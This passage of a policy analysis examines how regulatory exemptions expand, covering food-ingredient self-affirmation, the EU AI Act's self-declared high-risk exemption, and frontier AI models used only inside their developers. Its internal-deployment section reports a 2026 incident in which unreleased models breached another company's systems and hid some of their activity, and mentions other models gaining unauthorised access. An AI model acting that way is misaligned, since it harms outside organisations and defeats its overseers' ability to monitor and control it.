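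The same thing can happen among the 100 firms. Suppose the regulator can catch 16 relabelling firms a year, however many there are, and each firm judges its risk by the previous year's results. If 33 firms relabel, the chance of discovery is 16 in 33, just under half. At those odds two more firms relabel, which lowers the chance further. The number climbs from 33 to 35, 38, 43 and 49, and settles at 64. If the regulator can catch 17 firms a year, the number falls to 31, 27, 17 and then none. Real firms don't calculate so exactly, so the tipping point would be less sharp. But the example shows how an exemption can grow without any change in the law, the penalty or the regulator's budget.

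Rising compliance costs also push firms towards an exemption. If every firm's costs rose by half, the number relabelling would rise from 33 to 55 at a 50 percent chance of discovery, but only from 89 to 93 at a 5 percent chance. This complicates the original argument, because where discovery is least likely, nearly every firm that could gain from relabelling has already done it, so the exemption can't grow much further. An exemption that the regulator watches fairly well can grow more, and its growth would be easier to see.

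Lobbying can widen an exemption. The economist Mancur Olson and the political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why a few companies that each stand to gain a lot usually organise better than a large public that loses a little per person. Coglianese and colleagues apply this to a hardship exemption from US renewable fuel rules, which the EPA granted to a refinery owned by the investor Carl Icahn. His company gained a great deal, while each member of the public lost almost nothing. The public and rival companies learned of the decision only because someone leaked it to the press. Companies that already use an exemption also know what they would lose without it, which gives them a reason to defend it and ask for more. They don't always succeed, and Scheffler, one of Coglianese's colleagues on that work, has argued elsewhere that business does not control how US agencies write rules.

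Finally, an exemption can come to matter more because circumstances change. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the computing thresholds in AI laws count only the computing used to train a model, not the computing it uses when it runs, which is called inference. A developer can often get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer on each question. A model below the threshold could therefore become more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, without crossing it, even if no company relabels anything or breaks a rule.

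### Innocent reasons for growth

An exempt activity may grow simply because people find it useful. If lawmakers exempt research and the amount of research doubles, the exemption may be working as intended. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that some loopholes lead to innovations that benefit society.

An exemption may also widen because the original rule was too strict. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) holds that duties should match the risk and not be so heavy that they curb innovation. By that standard, widening an exemption can correct the rule. In 2015 the US agency that insures private pensions freed about 94 percent of pension plans and their sponsors from many of its reporting duties. The agency said it wanted to concentrate on the plans most likely to fail, but someone who saw only the percentage might suspect that the industry had captured its regulator.

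The right data can distinguish these explanations. If companies are relabelling, regulated activity should shrink as exempt activity grows, and doubtful claims should cluster near the boundary, as they did among Austrians who lived just short of a higher bracket. If exempt activity is growing because it is useful, regulated activity need not shrink. If the rule was too strict, the newly exempt cases should cause little harm. More than one explanation can apply to the same exemption. The parcel exemption, for example, met a real demand for cheap goods, and some senders also abused it.

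## Exemptions that developers grant themselves

Relabelling is easiest when the company that would gain from an exemption also decides whether it qualifies. American food law has let companies make this decision since 1958, and its history shows that a regulator may learn little about such an exemption. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, and EU lawmakers spent the first months of 2026 deciding whether companies should still have to disclose that they use it.

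### Ingredients "generally recognized as safe"

In 1958 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before adding a new substance to food. It exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. *Almost all new food chemicals greenlighted by industry, not the FDA* (2025), an analysis by the campaign group EWG, says Congress had common ingredients such as sugar, vinegar and baking soda in mind. But the law's wording also allows newly invented ingredients to qualify, because experts can base their view on either common use in food before 1958 or scientific studies, as GAO's *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010) explains.

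A company may decide on its own that an ingredient is GRAS and start selling it without telling anyone. The FDA has tried several ways of finding out what companies decide. In 1959 it published a list of GRAS substances but called a complete one "impracticable". From 1972 a company could petition the FDA to confirm that a substance was GRAS, and each petition led to a formal rule with public comments. The FDA found this too much work and in 1997 proposed voluntary notices instead, hoping that a simpler procedure would encourage more companies to come forward. It ran the notice programme on an interim basis for almost two decades before issuing a final rule in August 2016. A company that sends a notice gets one of three answers: the FDA has no questions, the notice doesn't give a sufficient basis for the claim, or the FDA has stopped evaluating the notice at the company's request.

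A company may keep selling an ingredient after an unfavourable answer from the FDA, unless the agency takes action against the ingredient as an unapproved additive. EWG's *Secret GRAS* describes a Japanese company that sent the FDA notices in 2008 and 2015 about GABA, a substance that carries signals between nerve cells. The FDA raised concerns about missing studies on reproduction and about how much people might consume, and the company withdrew both notices.

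When GAO reviewed the programme in 2010, FDA officials could not estimate how many ingredients companies had declared GRAS without notifying the agency. One international food company told GAO that it made about five such decisions a year, mostly about new uses of ingredients already considered safe. The FDA had not told companies how to document their decisions or checked that they were making them properly. It also had no guidance on conflicts of interest for companies' expert panels, which may consist of their own staff. GAO recommended that the FDA require basic information about every decision. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) reports that the agency had by then dealt with only a few of GAO's criticisms.

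### Counting what nobody had to report

GAO counted 274 notices from 1998 to 2008, about 25 a year. The total for human food had reached 1,234 by March 2025, according to FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the cost analysis for a rule the agency proposed in 2026. So companies sent about 960 notices in the sixteen years after GAO's count, or nearly 60 a year.

The rate of notices more than doubled, but use of the exemption may not have grown as much. A company that starts sending notices about decisions it used to keep to itself adds to the count, even if it uses the exemption no more than before. Companies have a commercial reason to send notices, because food manufacturers often prefer ingredients for which the FDA has said it has no questions.

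EWG found that from January 2000 to May 2025, companies sent the FDA GRAS notices for 863 new substances and petitions for full approval for only 10, so 98.8 percent took the GRAS route. The FDA evaluates notices even though it doesn't approve them, so EWG overstates the problem when it describes these substances as reaching the market without federal safety review. The figures do show that the exemption is now the normal route for a new ingredient. They are weaker evidence that the exemption took over during those years, because petitions were already rare at the start. Companies filed nine between 2000 and 2009 and one after that.

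Only estimates and partial lists exist for ingredients that companies never reported. Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Did Pew Health Group Find in its Review* (2012) summarises a study that put the number of chemicals allowed in American food in January 2011 at more than 10,000. Manufacturers or a flavour industry panel had cleared more than 3,000 of them. Tom Neltner of Pew told FoodNavigator (*Self-affirmed GRAS under fire again*, 2012) that about 2,000 of these were flavours for which the trade association had records. The FDA knew nothing about the other 1,000 or so, a number Pew's researchers reached by interviewing people in the industry and reading public documents.

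Two campaign groups have tried to identify the unreported ingredients. For a 2014 report, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) searched company websites, trade journals and public records and found 275 chemicals from 56 companies. EWG's *Secret GRAS* identified 111 in 2026 and found 49 of them on the labels of thousands of products. The groups searched separately and could find only ingredients that a company had mentioned somewhere, so the drop from 275 to 111 doesn't mean that the practice declined.

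The FDA's own estimates of unreported GRAS decisions have changed a great deal. Neltner and Maffini (2023), in *Secret GRAS determinations may outnumber those FDA reviews*, quote an FDA estimate that companies declared 82 new chemicals GRAS each year and did not report 18 of them to the agency. They thought 18 was too low. In 2026 the FDA's economists put the unreported number at about 77 a year, more than four times as many, but they had no new count. They took Pew's 1,000 as a minimum, chose 3,000 as a maximum and used the midpoint, 2,000. They then assumed that these substances had accumulated alongside the notices over 26 years, which gives 77 a year. Using 1,000 would have given 38. An estimate made this way can't show whether the annual number is rising, because it assumes a steady rate.

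The economists also assumed that unreported substances resemble reported ones, which is doubtful. A company can meet FDA officials before sending a notice, and GAO found that some companies decide not to send one when the officials expect the evidence to be insufficient. This would make ingredients with weaker evidence more likely to go unreported.

### Industry's defence and the proposed reform

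Defenders of the exemption point out that it does not lower the safety standard. A GRAS ingredient must meet the same test as an approved additive, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the data that establish its safety must be public. Even Neltner, a leading critic, has said that the standard is at least as high as for a petition. FDA officials told GAO that they weren't very worried about the ingredients missing from their records, because GRAS substances generally pose little risk. *The Future of GRAS*, from the food technologists' association IFT, argued that press coverage of GAO's report had ignored what the report said about the usefulness of the GRAS concept. According to JD Supra's *FDA’s Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*, supporters also say that the exemption fits the 1958 law, that it helps new ingredients reach the market, and that the FDA couldn't handle a notice for every ingredient.

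The claim of low risk is hard to test for ingredients that the FDA doesn't know about. In 2022 nearly 400 people became seriously ill after eating products made with tara flour, an ingredient nobody had notified the FDA about. EWG reports that the FDA learned of the possible danger only after people fell sick. This case shows that an agency can be unaware of a dangerous ingredient until it does harm, but one case among perhaps thousands of ingredients doesn't show that unreported ingredients are usually dangerous.

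The argument about workload has some force. The FDA answered 79 percent of notices within 180 days from 1998 to 2004, but only 44 percent from 2005 to 2008. Its economists expect making notices compulsory to add about 99 a year, which would cost the agency $1.9 million a year. They also expect about 6,740 short submissions on ingredients already in use, which would cost the agency about $23 million to process. A requirement that covered only new ingredients would be much easier to run, but it would leave the existing ones unknown.

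Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA in March 2025 to look into ending the practice, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Proposed Self-GRAS Rule May Take Ingredients Off the Table* (2026). The FDA published a proposed rule on 11 August 2026 and is taking comments until 9 December. Companies would have to send a notice for each new use of a substance, with some exceptions, such as substances the FDA has already authorised. For ingredients already on sale, they could send a short form without the safety data, as Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* explains, and keep selling them while the FDA reviews them. Companies would still declare the exemption themselves, but the FDA would now monitor it.

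A company that failed to notify the FDA would face a mild penalty. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the failure would not in itself make a food unlawful, though the FDA would take it into account if it later reviewed the ingredient. Ronholm (2026), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, an analysis for Consumer Reports, calls this enforcement weak and cites FDA staff who warn that they lack the people to carry out the rule. A company with a doubtful ingredient might reasonably conclude that sending a notice is riskier than not sending one.

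There may also be a dispute over whether the FDA can require notices without a new law, a question raised in Kelley Drye's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule*. The agency lost its rule on laboratory tests over a similar question. A new law could settle the matter, and JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?* counts four reform bills in Congress by April 2026.

### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of sensitive uses is so broad that, without an exemption, the high-risk duties could fall on a program that merely translates a job applicant's letter. Article 6(3) therefore allows a provider, roughly the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name, to conclude that the system is not high-risk after all. The system must pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and one way it could do so is by materially influencing the outcome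 of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions, given here with examples based on the Act's own recitals:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a draft.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human judgement without proper human review. A school might use one to check whether a teacher's marking had become inconsistent.
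- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. The Act uses EU data protection law's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or health.

All four conditions depend on what the system is intended to do. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes much of the evidence for its own claim. A food company has less control over its evidence, at least in principle, because its ingredient qualifies only if outside experts would generally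 agree, based on public data, that it is safe.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must show the assessment to a national authority on request. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database.

### A tool that sorts job applications

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes analysing and filtering job applications. Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts applications before a recruiter reads them, and a customer receives 500 applications for one job.

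If the tool only removes duplicates and files each application under the right vacancy, it performs a narrow procedural task, and the exemption fits well. If it scores applicants on how well they would do the job, it is profiling them, which makes it high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application and makes every decision.

A version between these two is harder to classify. Suppose the tool checks each application for a driving licence and five years' experience, then puts 120 in a folder marked "complete" and 380 in one marked "incomplete". The company says this is preparatory work. A lawyer could reply that comparing a named person's experience with a job's requirements already evaluates that person, and so counts as profiling.

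Even without profiling, the tool may influence who gets the job. Suppose it misreads the CVs of 40 qualified people and puts them in the "incomplete" folder. A recruiter with time for 150 applications reads all 120 in the other folder and 30 picked at random from the "incomplete" folder. On average she will find about 3 of the 40, and the other 37 will lose their chance without anyone deciding to reject them.

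The company could add a sentence to its instructions telling recruiters to read both folders in full. On paper, the tool would then do preparatory work, even if few recruiters followed the advice. The company might expect them to follow it, and a national authority would have trouble proving that it didn't.

### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the Act, one of which would have removed the duty to register exempted systems. The Commission considered registration a disproportionate burden on providers whose systems do only narrow or procedural tasks. Providers would still have had to write the assessment and produce it on request, but the exemption would have become unmonitored.

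The Commission had a reasonable point about harmless tools, since thousands of entries for translation and filing software could make it hard to find the few that deserve attention. But its description of these systems as narrow or procedural relies on the providers' own conclusions, and a register would help people find the mistaken ones. The Commission also said that the package would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it didn't alter which systems the Act regulates. That is true of the wording, but in practice providers might claim the exemption more freely if nobody could see them do it.

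The Commission estimated that the whole package would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. That total includes much broader changes, such as lighter duties for mid-sized firms, so it is little help in estimating the saving from dropping registration alone. Dropping registration would probably have saved little per system, because the provider would already have done the harder work of assessing its system and writing down its reasons. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. But one option was to keep registration with a shorter form, which lawmakers later chose.

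In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor argued that deleting the duty would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption when they shouldn't. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both put the duty back. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the deal they reached in May keeps registration but simplifies what providers have to enter. The amending law, which also postponed the high-risk duties, is dated 8 July 2026.

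The same law also narrowed the high-risk category by changing the definition of a "safety component". Under the new definition, an AI feature that only adds convenience or automation to a regulated product generally doesn't count as one unless its failure would create a safety risk. This may be sensible, but it means the exemptions began to widen before the high-risk duties had applied to anyone.

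### What the EU register will reveal

The two exemptions differ most in what officials and the public receive.

| | Food ingredients today | Food ingredients under the FDA's proposal | Article 6(3) systems from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the exemption applies? | The company | The company | The provider |
| Must it tell anyone? | No | Yes, the FDA | Yes, through the EU register |
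| Do officials see the evidence? | Only if the company sends a notice | Yes for new uses, but not at first for ingredients already on sale | Only if they ask |
| Can sales begin before officials have looked? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

From 2 December 2027, when the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin, the register should show how many systems providers claim are exempt. The FDA has never been able to make such a count for food ingredients. Providers must also register the systems they accept are high-risk, so researchers could compare the two groups. If the register listed 300 exempt hiring tools and 100 high-risk ones in 2028, and 900 and 100 two years later, the exempt share would have risen from 75 to 90 percent. Officials would then know to investigate whether providers of hiring tools were relabelling risky tools or building many more harmless ones.

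The count could also affect the exemption's scope. The Act lets the Commission add to or change the four conditions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that more systems are harmless. The Commission must remove a condition if similar evidence shows that people need the protection. Without a register, evidence for removing a condition would be especially hard to collect.

The register will reveal much less about whether each claim is right. Even the original 2024 version of the Act required only the system's name, its purpose, the condition it was supposed to meet and a short summary of the provider's grounds. The provider keeps the full assessment, and nobody has to approve an entry before sales begin. In the hiring example, the harmless filing tool and the one that loses 37 qualified applicants could have nearly identical entries. Under the original version, providers also didn't have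 to report how many customers use a system or how many people it affects. A sorting tool that grew from ten customers to ten thousand would still have one entry, so the register could show that the exemption is being used more often without showing that exempt systems affect more people.

Some systems will not appear in the public part of the register. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only officials can see. Providers have to register before they put a system on the market, so tools already on sale when the duty begins may never appear. A provider that thinks its product falls outside the sensitive fields needs no exemption, so it has nothing to register. The company with the sorting tool could call it general document software and tell customers that it isn't meant for recruitment. If recruiters bought it anyway, the register would not show their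 use, and the company would have no written assessment for an authority to request.

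## AI systems used only inside the company that built them

Customers, rivals and journalists can try a hiring tool that is on sale, and may notice that its maker has described it wrongly. Nobody outside the company can try a model that only its developer's staff use, yet most AI laws impose their main duties when a system is released. Kwon and Casper trace this to product safety law, which assumes that companies develop a product before they sell it and that harm comes from customers' use of it.

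### Development, testing and use by staff

Before releasing a model, a company does three things with it. In development, engineers train and adjust the model. In testing, they give it tasks to find out what it can do and where it fails. In internal deployment, the model does real work for the company, such as writing code that the company uses.

Training a model and using it inside the company can overlap. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6. A growing number of staff used early versions for their work during the last stage of training. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

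Suppose a company starts training a model in January, gives it to its engineers in May and releases it in November. A duty that begins at release takes effect ten months after training starts, when the engineers have already been using the model daily for six months. If the company never releases the model, the duty never takes effect.

The version that staff use can also be riskier than the public one. Kwon and Casper note that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. An internal system may be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, while a public chatbot can't do any of this on the company's servers.

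### What each law requires before release

| Law | Does it cover use by the developer's own staff? | Where officials would get information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably for systems, disputed for models | A general account of the company's safety processes, and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | Summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets |
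| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, for large frontier developers | A disclosure statement, and summaries every three months or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes, for large frontier developers | Summaries on similar terms, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Arguably, but officials could enforce it only on release | Whatever they ask for |

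**The European Union.** The AI Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service, even for its own use. On a plain reading, this covers a company that builds a coding assistant and gives it to its staff in the EU. Pistillo describes other ways the Act could apply, such as when the company counts as a "deployer" based in the EU or when people in the EU use the system's output. The Act's exemptions for scientific research and for work done before a system enters service are arguments against applying it to internal use.

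It is less clear whether the Act covers internal models than whether it covers internal systems. A system is a model together with the tools, permissions and interface that let people use it. The Act's scope provision mentions general-purpose models only where a provider places them on the market, so a model that nobody sells seems to fall outside the Act. But under one of the recitals (the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles), a model counts as on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this would cover most internal models in real use, because a company normally has to connect a model to tools and data before it can do much work.

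The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim this exclusion for its coding assistant, and a regulator could reply that the assistant writes the company's products. The regulator's argument seems stronger when a model helps build the next commercial model, but the company would have a stronger case if the model only drafted staff newsletters. Recitals guide how courts read the Act but can't create duties alone, and Pistillo still considered the whole question open in May 2026.

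Even if the Act covers internal models, officials may learn little about them. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk. But the detailed report on a model is due when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for internal models, regulators would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's processes. The detailed report might be due for internal models too if the recital's broad reading applied here.

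**California.** SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's own oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers must also review their assessments before they release a model or decide to "use it extensively internally". The public can read about the method, but developers send the results only to the state, in a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk.

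The word "any" matters, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them gives companies a reason to assess less. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, which must cover internal use. But each developer writes its own framework, so it largely decides how often and how thoroughly to assess risk.

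The schedule can also weaken the reporting duty. Suppose staff start using a model on 10 January and the company releases it on 10 July. Summaries sent at the end of March and June would reach the state before the release. If reporting only every December counted as a reasonable schedule, the company would not have to report the model until five months after its release.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's provisions on internal use. New York added a filing requirement that applies much earlier, before a developer releases a model or its staff start using it. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law's online copy) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But one filing could cover ten unreleased models, since the statement names only the developer.

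The Illinois General Assembly's bill text requires the framework to cover internal use too. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers there send summaries every three months or on a schedule that the state's emergency agency accepts. The yearly audit sets Illinois apart. Levi and colleagues describe it as a check on the developer's compliance with the law and on its internal controls. An auditor could find, for instance, that a company had skipped an assessment its own framework required.

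The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025, would let officials demand a system's code, data and weights, and would ban its deployment if the developer did not comply. But the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that uses its system only internally. Kwon and Casper think such a company could break the law for years without anyone finding out.

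### The last changes to California's bill

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models in internal use. The amended bill instead requires confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists these changes, which legislators made "to address opposition concerns".

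Another amendment limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases in which harm had already happened. In the amended bill, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage.
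- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A thief could copy the weights of an unreleased model, and the developer would have no duty to report the theft unless someone got hurt.

The amendments show how companies can obtain a wider exemption before any evidence exists about how they will use it. Nobody had yet used this exemption, so the change isn't an example of an exemption expanding under a law already in force. In an analysis dated six days after the amended text, the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

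The confidentiality may also keep the best evidence about the exemption from the legislators who would have to decide whether to narrow it, even though the state has that evidence on file. This may matter more than the loss of public scrutiny. According to the committee's analysis, officials may pass on incident reports and reports from employees, but the analysis does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. The yearly report that the emergency office owes legislators from January 2027 covers incidents. Arnold and Llerena find such limits on sharing confusing, since the summaries may be the most likely source of information that bears on national security.

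### Three gaps, and what later laws did about them

Kwon and Casper's analysis of January 2026 identifies three weaknesses that recur across the American and European rules.

One problem with these laws has been called scope ambiguity. A company can use a model for its work while still studying it as research, and the laws don't specify when the work use begins. In California and New York, much depends on the word "extensively", which neither state's law defines. Suppose 30 of a company's 3,000 employees use a model that writes 60 percent of the company's new code. That use would seem extensive when measured by the share of code, but not by the share of employees.

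Another weakness is that companies assess a model at set times while it keeps changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes its assessment in January and then gets new training and new tools every day in February. Its developer decides which changes are big enough to require a fresh disclosure. Small changes add up quickly, even when no single one looks important. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20 percent of the time, and each of 40 updates multiplies that rate by 1.02, it will end up succeeding 44 percent of the time.

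The remaining weakness is information, because almost everything that officials know about an internal system comes from its developer.

State laws signed since then have mainly addressed outsiders' lack of information. The Illinois audits will let someone outside a company check whether it is meeting its duties, though not before 2028. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two laws that California enacted that year. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

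The scope remains ambiguous because New York's statute still uses the word "extensively" without defining it, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows. New York's new office has the power to write rules and might use it to define the word. The timing of assessments has changed least. An Illinois auditor might check whether a company applied its own test for important changes, but the company would still have chosen the test.

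Kwon and Casper suggest replacing the line between research and deployment with a test of what a system does. Duties could begin when the company relies on the system's work, when the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with weaker safeguards. A regulator would have trouble checking any of these from outside the company. A threshold for the total computing a model uses as it runs would be easier to verify. It would cover the model that 30 people use to write most of the code, but also a harmless one that sorts millions of emails.

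### A breach that no state law clearly made reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested internally, mainly one kept for internal research, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. California was the only state with a frontier AI law in force at the time.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach required a report. Nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so it could only have qualified as an incident involving deception. They think the models may have deceived OpenAI, but that this was hard to establish from what the company had published. They think the behaviour probably fell outside what the test was designed to provoke. They are most doubtful that the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the harm was so far from mass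 death or a billion dollars in damage.

The state took a firmer view at a hearing on 10 August, where an official of its Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, outside investigators whom OpenAI had let in on limited terms reported that the models had hidden some of their activity. This strengthens the case that there was deception but is only weak evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition of an incident, so they would have left the same doubt if they had been in force.

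European rules come closer to covering such a case. According to Kwon and Casper, the code of practice asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even when a model is never released to the public. Whether that would apply to a model kept for research depends on the Act's scope, which is unsettled.

The public learned of the breach because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Having no duty to report the breach did not protect OpenAI from legal action. California's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging that it lacked adequate safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). But such a lawsuit depends on a victim outside the company, because no outsider has a reason to complain if a model does damage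 only within its developer's own network.

The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since reports of every failed login would overwhelm the agency. Arnold and Llerena propose a different rule, which would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. The July breach would easily meet that standard, since they call it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. Companies would have to guess what officials would find surprising, so Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to have the power to refine the rule.

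Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar events they have not disclosed, so the published cases can't show whether such events are becoming more common.

### Is the exempt activity coming to matter more?

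The wording of SB 53 has not changed since September 2025, and few developers are large enough to fall under its heavier duties. If the exemption for internal use has grown, it is probably because the exempt uses have become more consequential.

Several signs suggest that it has. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI was generating about 90 percent of the company's code by late 2025. OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Arnold and Llerena describe the systems in the July breach as more capable than any available to the public at the time. By September, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower AI development, according to Mission Local.

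This evidence has weaknesses. Executives benefit from impressing investors, a share of code is a poor measure of a share of research, and a letter in favor of slower development doesn't show what unreleased models can do. But the evidence is hard to dismiss, because employees who ask their own industry to slow down aren't promoting its products, and the July breach showed outsiders some of what an unreleased model could do.

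Internal models can come to matter more even if companies release models as promptly as before. Pistillo cites an estimate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks models can complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a model that stays internal for six months can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best public model can. When public models managed one-hour tasks, the internal model could handle tasks about 49 minutes longer. Once public models manage eight-hour tasks, the same six-month lead means tasks about six and a half hours longer. Regulators who watch only released models therefore miss more each year.

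Using models for AI research adds to this, because an unreleased model can shape every model the company releases. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public release for this reason. If an unreleased model has an undetected flaw and writes the training code for its successor, the flaw may affect customers who never had access to the original model.

Rules on release could also lead companies to use the exemption more, because each new duty at release makes it slightly more attractive to keep a model inside the company, unless a similar duty applies there. There is no good evidence that a company has withheld a model for this reason. OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model after the July breach, but Axios reports that it did so while re-evaluating its safety practices. A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public may be acting responsibly, but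 it would still be keeping its most dangerous model where officials can see the least.

### The case for lighter rules inside the company

A developer knows who its staff are and can train them, watch what they do and withdraw their access at once. It can't do this reliably with a hundred million outside users. This is a strong reason for lighter safety requirements when a model only answers employees' questions. It is a weaker reason for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because training users helps little when nobody is directing the system. The harm in July reached another company even though no customer was involved.

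Trade secrets are a more lasting concern. Rivals who learn what an unreleased model can do could work out which lines of research are succeeding, and a leak can't be undone. Kwon and Casper accept this but point to industries that already operate under outside scrutiny. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies give the FDA detailed plans before they begin trials. A similar arrangement for AI would require secure premises and officials who can understand what they are shown, and both would take time and money.

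The strongest objection to requiring permission whenever engineers turn off a model's safeguards comes from safety research. Some tests are useful only with the safeguards off, because engineers need to know what the model could do without them. If a team ran 50 such tests a year, one after another, and had to wait ten working days for permission each time, the waiting alone would take 500 working days, or about two years. A company under that rule would probably test less, and everyone would know less about its models.

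A quarterly summary of all 50 tests would involve no waiting. Arnold and Llerena prefer periodic reports for this reason, and mention METR's argument that such reports also remove the incentive to rush assessments just before a release. For a serious incident, they would accept a short initial notice, followed by a full account once the company has dealt with the problem.

### California's proposals for testing at every stage

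OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond reporting. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for containing their models. The state could order an emergency shutdown and could cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

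The recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Testing at every stage would largely end the dispute over what counts as extensive internal use, because a model would be tested before anyone used it. It would also give officials a source of information other than the developer. Its effects would depend largely on how the law defined a stage. Requiring an outside test of every update to a model in training could severely delay safety research, but with only one test in each broad phase, a model could change a great deal between tests.

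Officials could not use the shutdown power on a model they didn't know existed. Under SB 53, the state may not learn of an internal model until months after staff began using it, and may never learn of it if the developer's revenue is below $500 million.

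## Research exemptions

A company can also exempt a model from the rules by calling its work research, and the word is vague enough to make this worth trying. Suppose a drug company runs a careful blind trial of its own pill, publishes the results and then sells the pill. The trial isn't research if the word covers only work by universities and public institutes. It also isn't research if the word means work done only to learn something, since the company wants sales too. But the trial is plainly research if we judge it by its method, and it is both research and business if we judge it by how the results are used.

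A research exemption can depend on who does the work, why they do it, how they do it, or what they do with the results. Two cases from outside AI show how much work each of these tests exempts.

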